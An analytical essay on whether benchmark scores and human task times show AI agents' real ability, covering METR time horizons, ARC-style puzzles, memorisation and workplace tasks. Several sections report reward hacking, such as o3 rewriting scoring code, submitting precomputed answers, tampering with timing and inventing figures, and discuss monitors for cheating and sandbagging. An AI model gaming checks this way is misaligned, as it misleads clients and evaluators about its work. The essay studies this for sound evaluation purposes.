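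### Easy questions that models get wrong

If human time measured difficulty for models exactly, a leading model would almost never fail a task that takes a person a few seconds. For a model with a 16-hour horizon and a typical slope, METR's curve predicts about one failure in 1,800 attempts at a ten-second task.

In *Humanity’s First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) collected 544 questions that most people find easy. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many in front have no steam. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of a question.

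These models could answer the questions, since at least one of their four tries succeeded for every group of variants, but they couldn't do so reliably. Errors in visual perception caused 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text.

The failure rates don't show how often models fail easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues built the benchmark from questions that at least one of five models had already got wrong in four tries, and chose ones where a failure would seem absurd. It also contains many visual questions, while METR's tasks are mostly text. Scores are rising, and Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress over the previous six months. But the benchmark does show that even models that can do tasks that take people many hours can be unreliable on tasks that take people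 little time.

### Does each doubling represent the same improvement?

Even if human time predicted difficulty perfectly, equal steps in time might not be equal steps in ability. On the Celsius scale, going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same increase as going from 20 to 30. Gregory Lewis argues in *General capability* (2026) that no measure of AI capability has equal intervals like this. A student who scores six out of ten is probably better at mathematics than one who scores four, but it doesn't follow that the first student is 50% better.

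Lewis suggests that the time people need grows exponentially with difficulty. Someone who recalls multiplication tables in a second might need weeks with textbooks to answer a question from a graduate exam. If so, the time horizon of a model that improves at a steady rate will grow exponentially. In METR's data, the time horizon roughly doubled with each additional 6% or so on the raw score.

The choice of scale can change how large an advance looks. Lewis points out that the update from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was a bigger advance in minutes than all earlier progress in AI combined, because it more than doubled the time horizon. That is about 1.3 doublings, compared with about 13 between GPT-2 and Opus 4.5. Counting doublings seems more sensible, but METR's data can't show that each doubling took the same amount of improvement, and the flat stretch suggests that some took much less than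 others.

Lewis also thinks the apparent speed-up in 2024 could come partly from how METR combined its sets of tasks. Around then, models had mastered most of the single-step SWAA tasks and were progressing through the longer HCAST ones. If HCAST separates stronger from weaker models more sharply than SWAA does, steady improvement would look like acceleration. The flat stretch begins near the point where the two sets meet and could have had a similar effect.

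This is a good objection to the claim that AI capability itself is growing exponentially. It is weaker against a forecast of when agents will complete 40-hour software tasks, because that forecast doesn't need equal intervals. The forecast does assume that the trend will continue and that human time will keep predicting success on tasks longer than those METR has timed.

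## Whether equal scores mean equal ability when the methods differ

Suppose a contractor and an agent each complete 15 of 20 programming tasks. It is natural to conclude that they are equally good at programming, but that takes more than the two scores. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. The contractor and the agent met the same scoring rule.
2. The rule captures what matters in the result.
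3. Success on these tasks is evidence about similar tasks that neither has seen.
4. That evidence is as strong for the agent as for the contractor.

Therefore, equal scores show equal ability.

The *construct validity* of a test is how well it measures the ability its makers say it measures. A test can have good construct validity for people but poor validity for models, because its makers usually had in mind the ways people succeed and fail.

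Evaluators can make the first premise true by design, but the same rule can still penalise the two sides differently. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, compared people and models on puzzles whose answer is a grid of coloured cells. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 60.2% under the official rule, which rejects a correct grid in the wrong text format, and 72.5% when the researchers accepted other formats. People drew their answers in an editing tool, so they could not make text-formatting errors.

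### High scores without the work

The second premise fails when an agent reward hacks, meaning it produces signs of success, such as passed tests or a short running time, without doing the work. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes OpenAI's o3 rewriting scoring code, submitting a reference answer the scorer had already computed, and interfering with how running time was measured.

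An early version of o3 cheated in 0.7% of its HCAST runs. The rate on RE-Bench was about 30%, more than 43 times as high, possibly because agents could read the whole scoring program there. Misunderstanding the task doesn't explain all these cases. When METR asked o3 ten times whether one plan to cheat matched the user's intention, it answered "no" every time. Telling the model not to cheat made almost no difference on the one task where METR tried it.

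METR's contractors also had a financial reason to cheat, but METR knew of only one who had exploited a task in a similar way. A few others took the simpler option of starting the clock late. Still, a loophole that hardly affects the human baseline can greatly inflate an agent's score. Checks on the finished product can fail in the same way outside software. For example, they would miss the figures that the agent invented for scanned bills.

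### How rescoring changes the result

METR's reviewers can look for reward hacking on RE-Bench by checking unusually high scores first. That doesn't work on HCAST, where honest and dishonest successes often both score 1, so METR has a language model read the record of each run.

Both methods of finding hacks miss some. On one set of RE-Bench runs, METR found three hacks by checking high scores and four by using the language model. Two of these were found by both methods, so the total was five. If the methods missed cases independently, the best estimate of the true number would be 3 × 4 / 2 = 6. The true number could be higher, because both methods might well miss a subtle hack.

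Reviewers also have to decide what counts as cheating. On one task, agents often wrote code to try to read the answers, which were not there. METR counted this as reward hacking but acknowledged that it is unclear whether looking for nonexistent answers is cheating.

After the review, METR has to score the flagged runs. Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at a task, of which four succeed honestly, two fail and four cheat. Its success rate is 40% if the cheating runs count as failures, 80% if they count as successes, and 67% if METR leaves them out. The choice made an enormous difference for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested in its standard scaffold. METR (2026) calculated its 50% time horizon in all three ways:

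| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. METR does not consider any of them a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

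Counting cheating as failure makes sense for a client, who wants to know how often the agent will deliver real work. It is less suitable for measuring the limit of a model's ability, because an agent that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it. Excluding the runs where agents cheated would avoid biasing the estimate only if they cheated equally often on easy and hard tasks. For GPT-5.6 Sol, doing so removed all the data for several of the long tasks that most affect the estimate.

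The newest models from some companies cheat much less than others. Gray Swan, an AI security company, tested models in 25 scenarios and found reward hacking rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that the rates were 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a scoring rule that works for one model will work for another.

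Even an agent with only a 0.8% chance of cheating at each opportunity has about a one in three chance of cheating at least once in 50 opportunities. METR warned in 2025 that penalising models for detected cheating could teach them to cheat in ways that monitors miss, so less detected cheating does not always mean less cheating. Scores can also understate ability if an agent deliberately underperforms, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes work on monitors that look for both this and cheating.

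### A machine that looks up every answer

Even a perfect scoring rule doesn't show whether the third and fourth premises are true. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that could hold a typed conversation for an hour by using its programmers' list of every sensible conversation of that length. Each time the other person types something, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with everything typed so far and sends the next line.

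The list would be far too long to build, but Block asked what we should think of the machine if it existed. It would converse as sensibly as a person, but only by matching text. Block concluded that intelligence depends on how a system produces its answers as well as on what they are.

The complete list would let the machine handle any one-hour conversation, including one that nobody had ever had. Its success would therefore be good evidence that it would succeed in new conversations of up to an hour, and the third premise would hold within that limit. Someone who accepts Block's example can still trust the machine's next answer while denying that it is intelligent.

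A lookup table is a bigger problem for evaluators when it is incomplete. Suppose a program looks up answers in a table of every sum of two whole numbers from 0 to 999, which has a million entries. It gets 20 out of 20 on a test of three-digit addition, the same as a person who adds column by column. The person can also add four-digit numbers but the program can't, so their scores on a four-digit test would be very different.

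The fourth premise can be made exact. The strength of a success as evidence is

P(success if the worker has the ability) / P(success if the worker lacks it)

Suppose a person or model with a certain skill succeeds on a task 90% of the time. Without the skill, a person succeeds by luck 2% of the time, but a model succeeds 30% of the time because it has memorised some solutions. Success is therefore 45 times as likely with the skill as without it for the person, but only 3 times as likely for the model. If each had a 50% chance of having the skill before the test, one success raises that chance to 98% for the person and 75% for the model.

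### Solutions in the training data

A model may have memorised a benchmark's solutions if they were in its training data. METR therefore labels its HCAST tasks by how private they are, as abstractapplic explains:

| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Fully private | Only METR has seen and used the task |
| Public problem | The task is online, but the solution is not |
| Public solution | The task and the solution are both online |
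| Easy to memorise | The solution is online and looks particularly easy for a model to memorise |

The labels record only what METR knows. abstractapplic, who wrote a task marked as fully private, points out that METR would have had trouble finding out if its author had reused the ideas elsewhere. A task's date gives firmer evidence, since a model can't have trained on a task written after its training ended.

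To see whether memorisation affected METR's forecast, abstractapplic reran the analysis with only the fully private HCAST tasks. The forecast date for agents being able to do month-long tasks moved to mid-2039, about a decade later. METR's Kwa and Kinniment replied that the filter had removed not only public tasks but also the very short SWAA tasks, which METR wrote itself and never published. Without them, models from before 2023 failed everything and had no measurable horizon, so the trend was based on about two years of models instead of six.

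Kwa estimated that using 32 tasks instead of 170 widens the error bars by a factor of √(170/32), or 2.3, and that fitting a trend to a third of the date range widens them by another factor of three, for a total of about seven. When Kwa reran the trend from 2024 using only private HCAST tasks, the 80% interval for the date ran from early 2026 to mid-2047, which is nearly useless as a forecast.

abstractapplic then put the short tasks back and corrected a separate mistake, having counted a month as 730 hours of clock time instead of 167 hours of work. The new date was mid-2030, only about half a year later than with all the tasks. Using only models since GPT-4o, it was mid-2029, a delay of two years.

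METR's argument was stronger, and abstractapplic edited the post to say so. The corrected analysis shows no sign that memorisation produced the overall trend, but with so few private tasks, it could easily miss a moderate effect. abstractapplic still worries that later models are more likely to have been trained on the tasks, which would make progress look faster than it is.

A developer could also raise a model's score without having any of the solutions. *How to game the METR plot* notes that the HCAST paper describes every task in an appendix, and that most of METR's few tasks in the two-to-four-hour range came from cybersecurity contests. Training a model on other such contests would probably lengthen its time horizon. The model would really be better at these contests, but the longer horizon would suggest it had improved at software work in general.

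### Right answers from unintended rules

A model can also solve a task it has never seen by a method that works only on some tasks of that kind. Beger and colleagues looked for this directly in their puzzle study. They used ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles built around 16 simple concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "top and bottom". Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

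The researchers tested three models from 2025: o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Each had to give a finished grid and state its rule in words. Team members classed a rule as *intended* if it used the puzzle designers' concept, *unintended* if it fitted all the examples in some other way, and *incorrect* if it did not fit the examples. The human answers and written rules came from participants in an earlier study, recruited through Prolific.

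The next table gives the results when models received the grids as numbers and could run Python code. The last four columns break down only the correct answers.

| | Correct answers | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule | Unclear or missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
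| People | 73% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

The model o3 scored slightly higher than people, but about 27% of its correct answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% of people's correct answers.

In one puzzle, the rule was to find the shape at the bottom of a stack of overlapping shapes. Claude Sonnet 4 instead picked the colour that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it. This method worked on the examples and would have worked on every test grid for that puzzle, so more test grids of the same kind would not have revealed the difference. It would fail on a stack where the bottom shape filled more of its rectangle than another shape did.

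Other rules depended on the numbers representing the colours. For a puzzle about removing the top and bottom objects, Gemini's rule sorted the shapes by size, broke ties by colour number, and removed the first two. The numbers are arbitrary labels, so the rule would give a different result if red were 7 instead of 2.

Unintended rules accounted for 27% of o3's correct answers and 7% of people's, but the size of that gap is uncertain. Nearly a fifth of people's correct answers had a rule that was missing or too unclear to classify. If all of those answers relied on unintended rules, the human figure would be 26%. That is very unlikely, but the gap does depend on how many of them did. Of all the puzzles, o3 solved 55% with both a correct grid and an intended rule, while people solved between 54% and 68% that way.

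People also saw coloured pictures while the models were given tables of numbers, so some of the difference in method may come from the format. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that people given the tables might have used numerical shortcuts too. A stated rule may also not be how the solver got the answer, although the rules matched the finished grids, right or wrong, in over 90% of the cases the team examined.

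The human score also depends on the number of attempts. The 73% counts only first attempts. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) gives 25% for GPT-4 and 91% for people in the same earlier study. The 91% is probably higher than the 73% because it includes later attempts.

Scores can also underestimate a model's ability. When the models received pictures, o3's accuracy fell to 29.2%, but its output included the intended rule for 40.0% of the puzzles. It often seemed to identify the concept but misread the grid's size or put a shape in the wrong place.

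### When the method doesn't matter

A firm that wants three years of invoices in one spreadsheet has little reason to care whether the worker typed the figures or wrote a script, as long as the figures are right. Clients routinely judge human contractors by their results, and few ask how a contractor thought about the problem.

Millière and Rathkopf argue that distrusting a method because it isn't human is a bias, which they call *mechanistic chauvinism*. A model might learn a procedure for addition that differs from the one people use. If the procedure works on any two numbers, the model can add, and it might even add better than people do. Millière and Rathkopf accept human abilities as a starting point for finding out what models can do, but they don't think every real ability must match a human one.

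Beger and colleagues say that unintended rules are not wrong, and that methods unlike ours can be an advantage, for instance in finding new patterns in protein sequences. Millière and Rathkopf don't defend every method that gets the right answers. They deny that a model with a giant table of memorised sums can add, because it couldn't handle new sums. Both views are therefore compatible with testing whether a method keeps working when the task changes.

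The buyer's argument holds when the task is fixed and the results can be reliably checked. If the firm can compare every row with the original invoice, it needs only the score on that job, even if a lookup table did the work.

Equal scores are much weaker evidence of equal ability when a firm wants to know what will happen next year. Suppose a contractor and an agent both get all of this year's invoices right, but the agent's script finds the total by taking the last number on the page. Next year, one supplier adds a phone number at the bottom. A contractor who reads the invoice would still find the total, but the script would enter the phone number as the amount due.

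The method also affects what errors look like. Suppose the contractor and the agent each get 990 of 1,000 invoices right. The contractor's ten errors are scattered typing mistakes, while the agent's all come from misreading one supplier's date format. If a second contractor repeats the work and makes independent mistakes at the same rate, both contractors will be wrong on only 0.1 invoices on average, so comparing their spreadsheets will expose nearly every error. A second run of the agent may misread the same ten dates, in which case comparing the two runs would reveal none of these errors. But once somebody spots one of them, a single correction to the script can fix all ten.

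### Telling a general method from a narrow one

The simplest test is to change something that shouldn't matter. In two sets of grid puzzles, ARC-AGI-1 and the harder ARC-AGI-2, Beger and colleagues replaced the ten digits that stand for colours with symbols such as "?" and "&", then gave both versions to GPT-5.2. Its accuracy on ARC-AGI-1 fell from 77.2% to 63.2% in one run and from 80.8% to 67.1% in another. On ARC-AGI-2, it fell from about 23% to about 15% on average. They take this as a sign that the model had adapted too closely to the usual digits during training.

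Changing a task can make it harder for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. Millière and Rathkopf describe a dispute over puzzles such as "if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" Language models matched people on these in 2023, then did worse when researchers shuffled the alphabet. One side concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. The other replied that a shuffled alphabet requires counting positions, which those models did badly without a tool for running code.

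A control task can check whether a model has the basic skills a puzzle requires. If a model can't count positions in a shuffled alphabet even when there is no analogy to solve, its failure on the full puzzle is weak evidence that it can't solve analogies. For the same reason, an evaluator could ask GPT-5.2 to copy a grid of symbols before asking it to solve one. Giving people the same altered puzzles would show whether the changes make them harder for people too.

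New tasks are a better guard against memorisation. For *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that generated 1,600 new puzzles for the 16 concepts, each with ten test grids. They tested open-weight models, which are weaker than the leading closed models. The best model got 63.5% of the test grids right on average, but every model got all ten right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles.

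If a model either had a fully reliable rule for a puzzle or always failed it, the second of those two figures would also be about 63%. If it had an independent 63.5% chance of solving each grid, the second figure would be about 1%. The actual figure is between the two, so the models must often have had a rule that worked on only some grids, or have made mistakes in applying a good one.

Mondorf and colleagues also examined the models' internal activity. Puzzles that required the same operation, such as moving or recolouring an object, produced similar patterns of activity even when their rules differed a lot. The patterns matched the designers' concepts, such as "inside and outside", less closely. The models seem to have general categories that differ from the ones the designers chose, which supports Millière and Rathkopf's point.

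Leading models now also do well in some unfamiliar settings, such as the ARC-AGI-3 games, where memorised answers would be little help. OpenAI quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation describing GPT-6 Astra's results as a "meaningful step change" in handling new environments.

Evaluators can also compare which tasks each side fails. Suppose a person and a model each solve 75% of a set of puzzles. If their successes were unrelated, they would both be right on 56% of the puzzles and both wrong on 6%, and so would agree on 62.5%. A standard measure called Cohen's kappa shows how far the actual agreement exceeds this:

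(actual agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If the person and the model agreed on 80% of the puzzles, kappa would be (0.80 − 0.625) / 0.375, or about 0.47. A kappa near zero would mean that knowing which puzzles the person failed doesn't help predict which ones the model will fail.

Beger and colleagues found no significant relationship between which concepts were hard for people and which were hard for models. People got 61% of the counting puzzles right and o3 got 80%, but on puzzles about cleaning up stray cells, people got 89% and o3 got 46.7%. The researchers think o3 did poorly on the clean-up puzzles partly because it had to reproduce a large grid, whereas the answer to a counting puzzle is often a single row. A client could use such results to check an agent's work most carefully where agents tend to fail, even if people rarely fail there.

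The last option is to read the record of what the agent did. In a pilot with OpenAI, METR built a classifier to look for reward hacking in o3's written reasoning and ran it on 2,752 past responses. METR's reviewers read the flagged reasoning and confirmed that it was about reward hacking. Reading the steps can expose a copied answer or an invented figure that doesn't show in the final file. But it takes time and knowledge of the task, and METR expects it to get harder for reviewers to tell a clever shortcut from a cheat as models improve.

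## Whether scores against contractors predict performance in real jobs

An agent that ties with a contractor has matched someone without an employee's knowledge of the firm. On the invoice job, a bookkeeper might know that one supplier sends every bill twice and that the finance director wants credit notes on a separate sheet. The contractor and the agent would probably miss both details, and a scoring program based on the task description wouldn't penalize either of them.

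Benchmark tasks are also defined in advance. At work, as Lee points out, tasks are often connected to other tasks and involve other people. It may be unclear what needs doing, the goal may change partway through, and colleagues may disagree afterwards about whether the result is good. A worker who asks the right question early can save a week of work, but a benchmark with nobody to ask can't measure that skill.

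Comparisons with professionals have some of the same limits. Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaves out projects that need direct contact with the client. On GDPval, early models seemed weaker in occupations where people have to work out what a client really wants, according to Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*.

Like a win rate, a success rate counts all failures equally. Suppose an employee and an agent each handle 95 of 100 supplier payments correctly. The employee's five errors are late payments that cost $20 each, or $100 in total. The agent makes four late payments, also at $20 each, and sends a fifth payment to the wrong account, which costs $5,000, for a total of $5,080.

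In some ways, real jobs may suit agents better than benchmark tasks do. A firm can give an agent its old emails, manuals and code, which the agent can read much faster than a new employee could. The firm therefore has to test the agent on a particular job to find out whether the benchmark score is too high or too low for that job.

### Messier tasks in METR's own suite

Kwa and colleagues looked for the effect within METR's original tasks. They listed several ways in which these tasks are tidier than difficult real work, and Witkin quotes their list. A program scores every task, and no task involves other autonomous agents. Few tasks require careful use of a limited resource or penalize a single mistake, and the environment usually stays the same unless the agent changes it.

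The researchers defined 16 *messiness* factors based on such differences and counted how many applied to each task that takes people a minute or longer. The average was about 3, and no task scored above 8. They estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15, more than any task in the suite.

Models did worse on messier tasks, even after Kwa and colleagues accounted for task length. Each additional point of messiness lowered the average success rate by about eight percentage points. Three more points would therefore lower a 50% success rate to about 26%. On a typical METR success curve, making the task 3.3 times as long would have the same effect.

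Agents' success rates rose at a similar pace on the messier and cleaner halves of the tasks, and Kwa and colleagues saw no sign of a plateau on the messier half. They concluded that messiness lowers scores without clearly slowing progress.

In the same analysis, no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. Witkin argues that METR should have made this its main result, because those tasks are closer to what software engineers do.

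Witkin is right that the main chart made the models look more useful than they were. But the 30% also depends on how long the messier tasks were, and the models date from early 2025 or before. METR's finding about the trend is more useful for forecasting, as long as the pattern continues above a messiness score of 8. The suite had no tasks messy enough to test that.

### Code that passes the tests but needs more work

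In August 2025, METR compared automatic scoring with human review on 18 issues from two large open-source projects. Fifteen came from stdlib, a JavaScript library with 8 million lines of code, and three from Hypothesis, a Python testing tool. The maintainers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours to resolve each issue, averaging 1.3 hours.

An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted the issues in a simple scaffold. A program then ran the tests from the maintainers' solutions, which the agent had not seen. For 15 of the issues, a reviewer also examined one submission and judged whether the project could accept it without substantial extra work.

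The agent passed the tests 38% of the time, but the reviewers found none of the 15 submissions acceptable as they were. They recorded these problems:

| Problem | 11 submissions that failed the tests | 4 submissions that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Missing or poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or similar errors | 73% | 75% |
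| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

One issue required a function that cuts text without splitting an emoji in two. The agent's code passed the tests and worked as well as the maintainer's. But the agent added checks the project didn't need, didn't use an existing function that did part of the job, and didn't provide adequate tests or documentation. The reviewer estimated that a person could fix all this in 15 minutes.

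Reviewers estimated that the four submissions that passed would take an average of 26 minutes to repair, about a third of the time maintainers took on an average issue. An unacceptable submission could still save a maintainer most of an hour, minus review time. These estimates are rough because the reviewers were not the original maintainers and could compare the agent's code with a finished solution.

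The result is strong evidence that passing tests doesn't make code ready to use. It is weaker evidence of how often passing code falls short, because only four of the reviewed submissions had passed. Even if half of all passing submissions were acceptable, all four would be rejected about 6% of the time. Both projects also have strict standards, and a firm that needs a short script for internal use may not care about formatting. Some of the problems might also disappear if a reviewer told the agent that it had forgotten the documentation.

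The 38% result was close to what METR's benchmark would predict. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about an hour, and a typical success curve gives a model with that horizon a 44% chance on a 1.3-hour task. But the 1.3 hours is based on maintainers' times, while the benchmark uses contractors' times. If a newcomer needed about 2.5 hours, the prediction would fall to 31%. With only 18 issues, the 95% interval runs from 19% to 57%, so the result is consistent with both predictions.

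METR suggests that the difference between maintainers and contractors should make the issues easier than benchmark tasks of the same listed length. This seems backwards, because a task that takes a maintainer an hour would usually take a contractor longer, so it should be harder than a task that takes a contractor an hour.

In an earlier METR experiment, which supplied the 18 issues, AI tools had the surprising effect of slowing down experienced open-source developers. The test helps explain why. If the tools often wrote code that worked but didn't meet the project's standards, the developers would have had to spend time repairing it.

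Newer agents did better with the maintainer of the NanoGPT speedrun, who thought the project could in principle use about 70% of their ideas, according to The Decoder. But that estimate doesn't show how often today's agents would meet the documentation and testing standards of a project like stdlib.

### The tasks that OpenAI's researchers delegate

An AI company can also measure how well agents do the work its own staff give them. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reported that agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

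OpenAI estimated the human times instead of recording people doing the tasks. For its first *Research acceleration* report, published in September 2026, an AI agent classified past work sessions, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably need. OpenAI updated the method for November, according to Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs*, but still estimated the human times.

The September analysis left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Suppose 40 of 100 tasks clearly succeed, 40 clearly fail and 20 remain uncertain. The reported success rate would be 50%, while the true rate could be from 40% to 60%. Tasks that need judgment probably have uncertain outcomes more often, so leaving out uncertain tasks may tilt the sample towards work that is easy to check.

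In the last six months of the September data, researchers stepped in to help agents at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. The November rates are for tasks that agents completed on their own.

The agents' success varied greatly with the kind of work. OpenAI reports success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates for broader categories of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

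Because of these differences, the overall success rate can change even when the agents stay the same. Suppose researchers delegate only monitoring, where agents succeed 79% of the time, and the kind of coding where they succeed 25% of the time. If monitoring grows from a fifth of the tasks to half, the overall rate rises from 36% to 52%. OpenAI warns that changes in what researchers delegate may explain part of the improvement since March. Such changes could also lower the rate, since people may trust better agents with harder work.

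An agent that fails half its tasks can still be very helpful if a researcher can start several, notice failures quickly and do other work in the meantime. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) describes an internal poll in which 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to having a mid-career engineer and a 2024 model. Two thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once at peak times.

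### Are benchmark horizons thirty times too long?

The writer Ramez Naam uses these company figures to argue that benchmarks badly overstate what agents can do at work. Naam estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolating METR's chart with Epoch AI's capability index puts those task lengths at roughly nine hours and six hours, or 33 and 41 times as long.

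Naam's figure of 16 minutes is higher than the one OpenAI reported because it adjusts for researchers giving agents ambiguous or impossible tasks, and for errors in the agents' tools. This adjustment is reasonable for a comparison with METR's benchmark, whose tasks are meant to be clear and solvable. An employer would care more about the unadjusted figure, because unclear requests and broken tools are part of the job.

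Some of the gap may come from the extrapolation, since METR measured a four-hour 80% horizon for Claude Mythos Preview, which is only 15 times Naam's figure for OpenAI. The ratio is probably higher for the newest models, which are better than Mythos Preview.

The choice of 80% also matters. A success curve through OpenAI's two published rates, with each group of tasks placed at the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale, gives these horizons:

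| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success at 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success at 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The October figure for 80% matches Naam's partly by luck, since it includes none of Naam's adjustments. Both 80% figures are rough because they apply to much shorter tasks than those in the two groups.

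The 50% horizon in the table doubles about every five months, while the 80% horizon barely changes, because the October curve is flatter. Naam argues that OpenAI's real 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than forecasts predicted. That may be true even though agents improved quickly on longer tasks. Random errors in the estimated human times could also flatten the curve and make the 80% horizon too short.

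The gap is somewhat smaller at 50% success. If the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons is the same as in METR's original study, an 80% horizon of nine hours would imply a 50% horizon of about 35 to 53 hours, which is 16 to 24 times the 2.2 hours from OpenAI's data.

A larger correction may be needed because METR's task lengths are based on how long newcomers take. Naam accepts that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. A full tenfold correction would reduce the gap from a factor of 33 to about three.

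The correction could also be a fixed delay, like the extra 64 to 93 minutes that contractors needed on METR's own repository. If OpenAI's estimates are for its own researchers, a 16-minute task might then take a newcomer 80 to 109 minutes, and the gap with the benchmark would be about five- to sevenfold. This calculation relies on only four jobs, and no correction applies if OpenAI estimated the time for a newcomer.

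The human times on both sides are inexact. ErnestScribbler calculated a factor of 2.3 for a shared error in METR's times, but even that would explain only a small part of a thirtyfold gap.

The remaining gap probably reflects a real difference in the tasks. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI found that its models did worse on employees' tasks than on METR's original suite, though people disagree about why. Naam makes a good case against reading a nine-hour benchmark horizon as nine hours of reliable work in a company. But 33 is not a general conversion rate, because the gap could be much smaller at a firm with tidy, well-described tasks than at one whose tasks depend on years of unwritten knowledge.

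### Tasks that call for judgment

For METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues also tested models on work that is hard to score automatically. In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. But METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while it rated models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". Both results can be true if a design can be competent without being one METR would choose to run.

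The researchers judged designs for their own field, so this comparison is more like an employer's assessment of work than a contractor baseline. An agent could outperform most contractors at designing evaluations and still produce nothing a specialist organisation wants.

In another task, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. This comparison needs a standard for the right rating, and philosophers often disagree about how good an argument is. If the standard comes from other people's ratings, human participants who share the raters' training and taste have an advantage. A model's lower score could then reflect unusual preferences, poor reasoning, or both.

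Models may lag on such tasks because of how companies train them. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at practice tasks, works well when a program can check each answer. It is harder to use when success is poorly defined or takes months to confirm, as with choosing a research direction. Matt Putz, who worked on the METR update, expects trends on these tasks to remain hard to establish.

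OpenAI's researchers describe a similar weakness in daily work. Agents still struggle with research judgment and planning experiments, and work that looks finished can need substantial correction, TechRadar reports. The researchers responsible for the first stage of GPT-6 Astra's training credited people with every central idea they named. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released about two months later, some described developing ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited the agent with key insights, according to Infobae.
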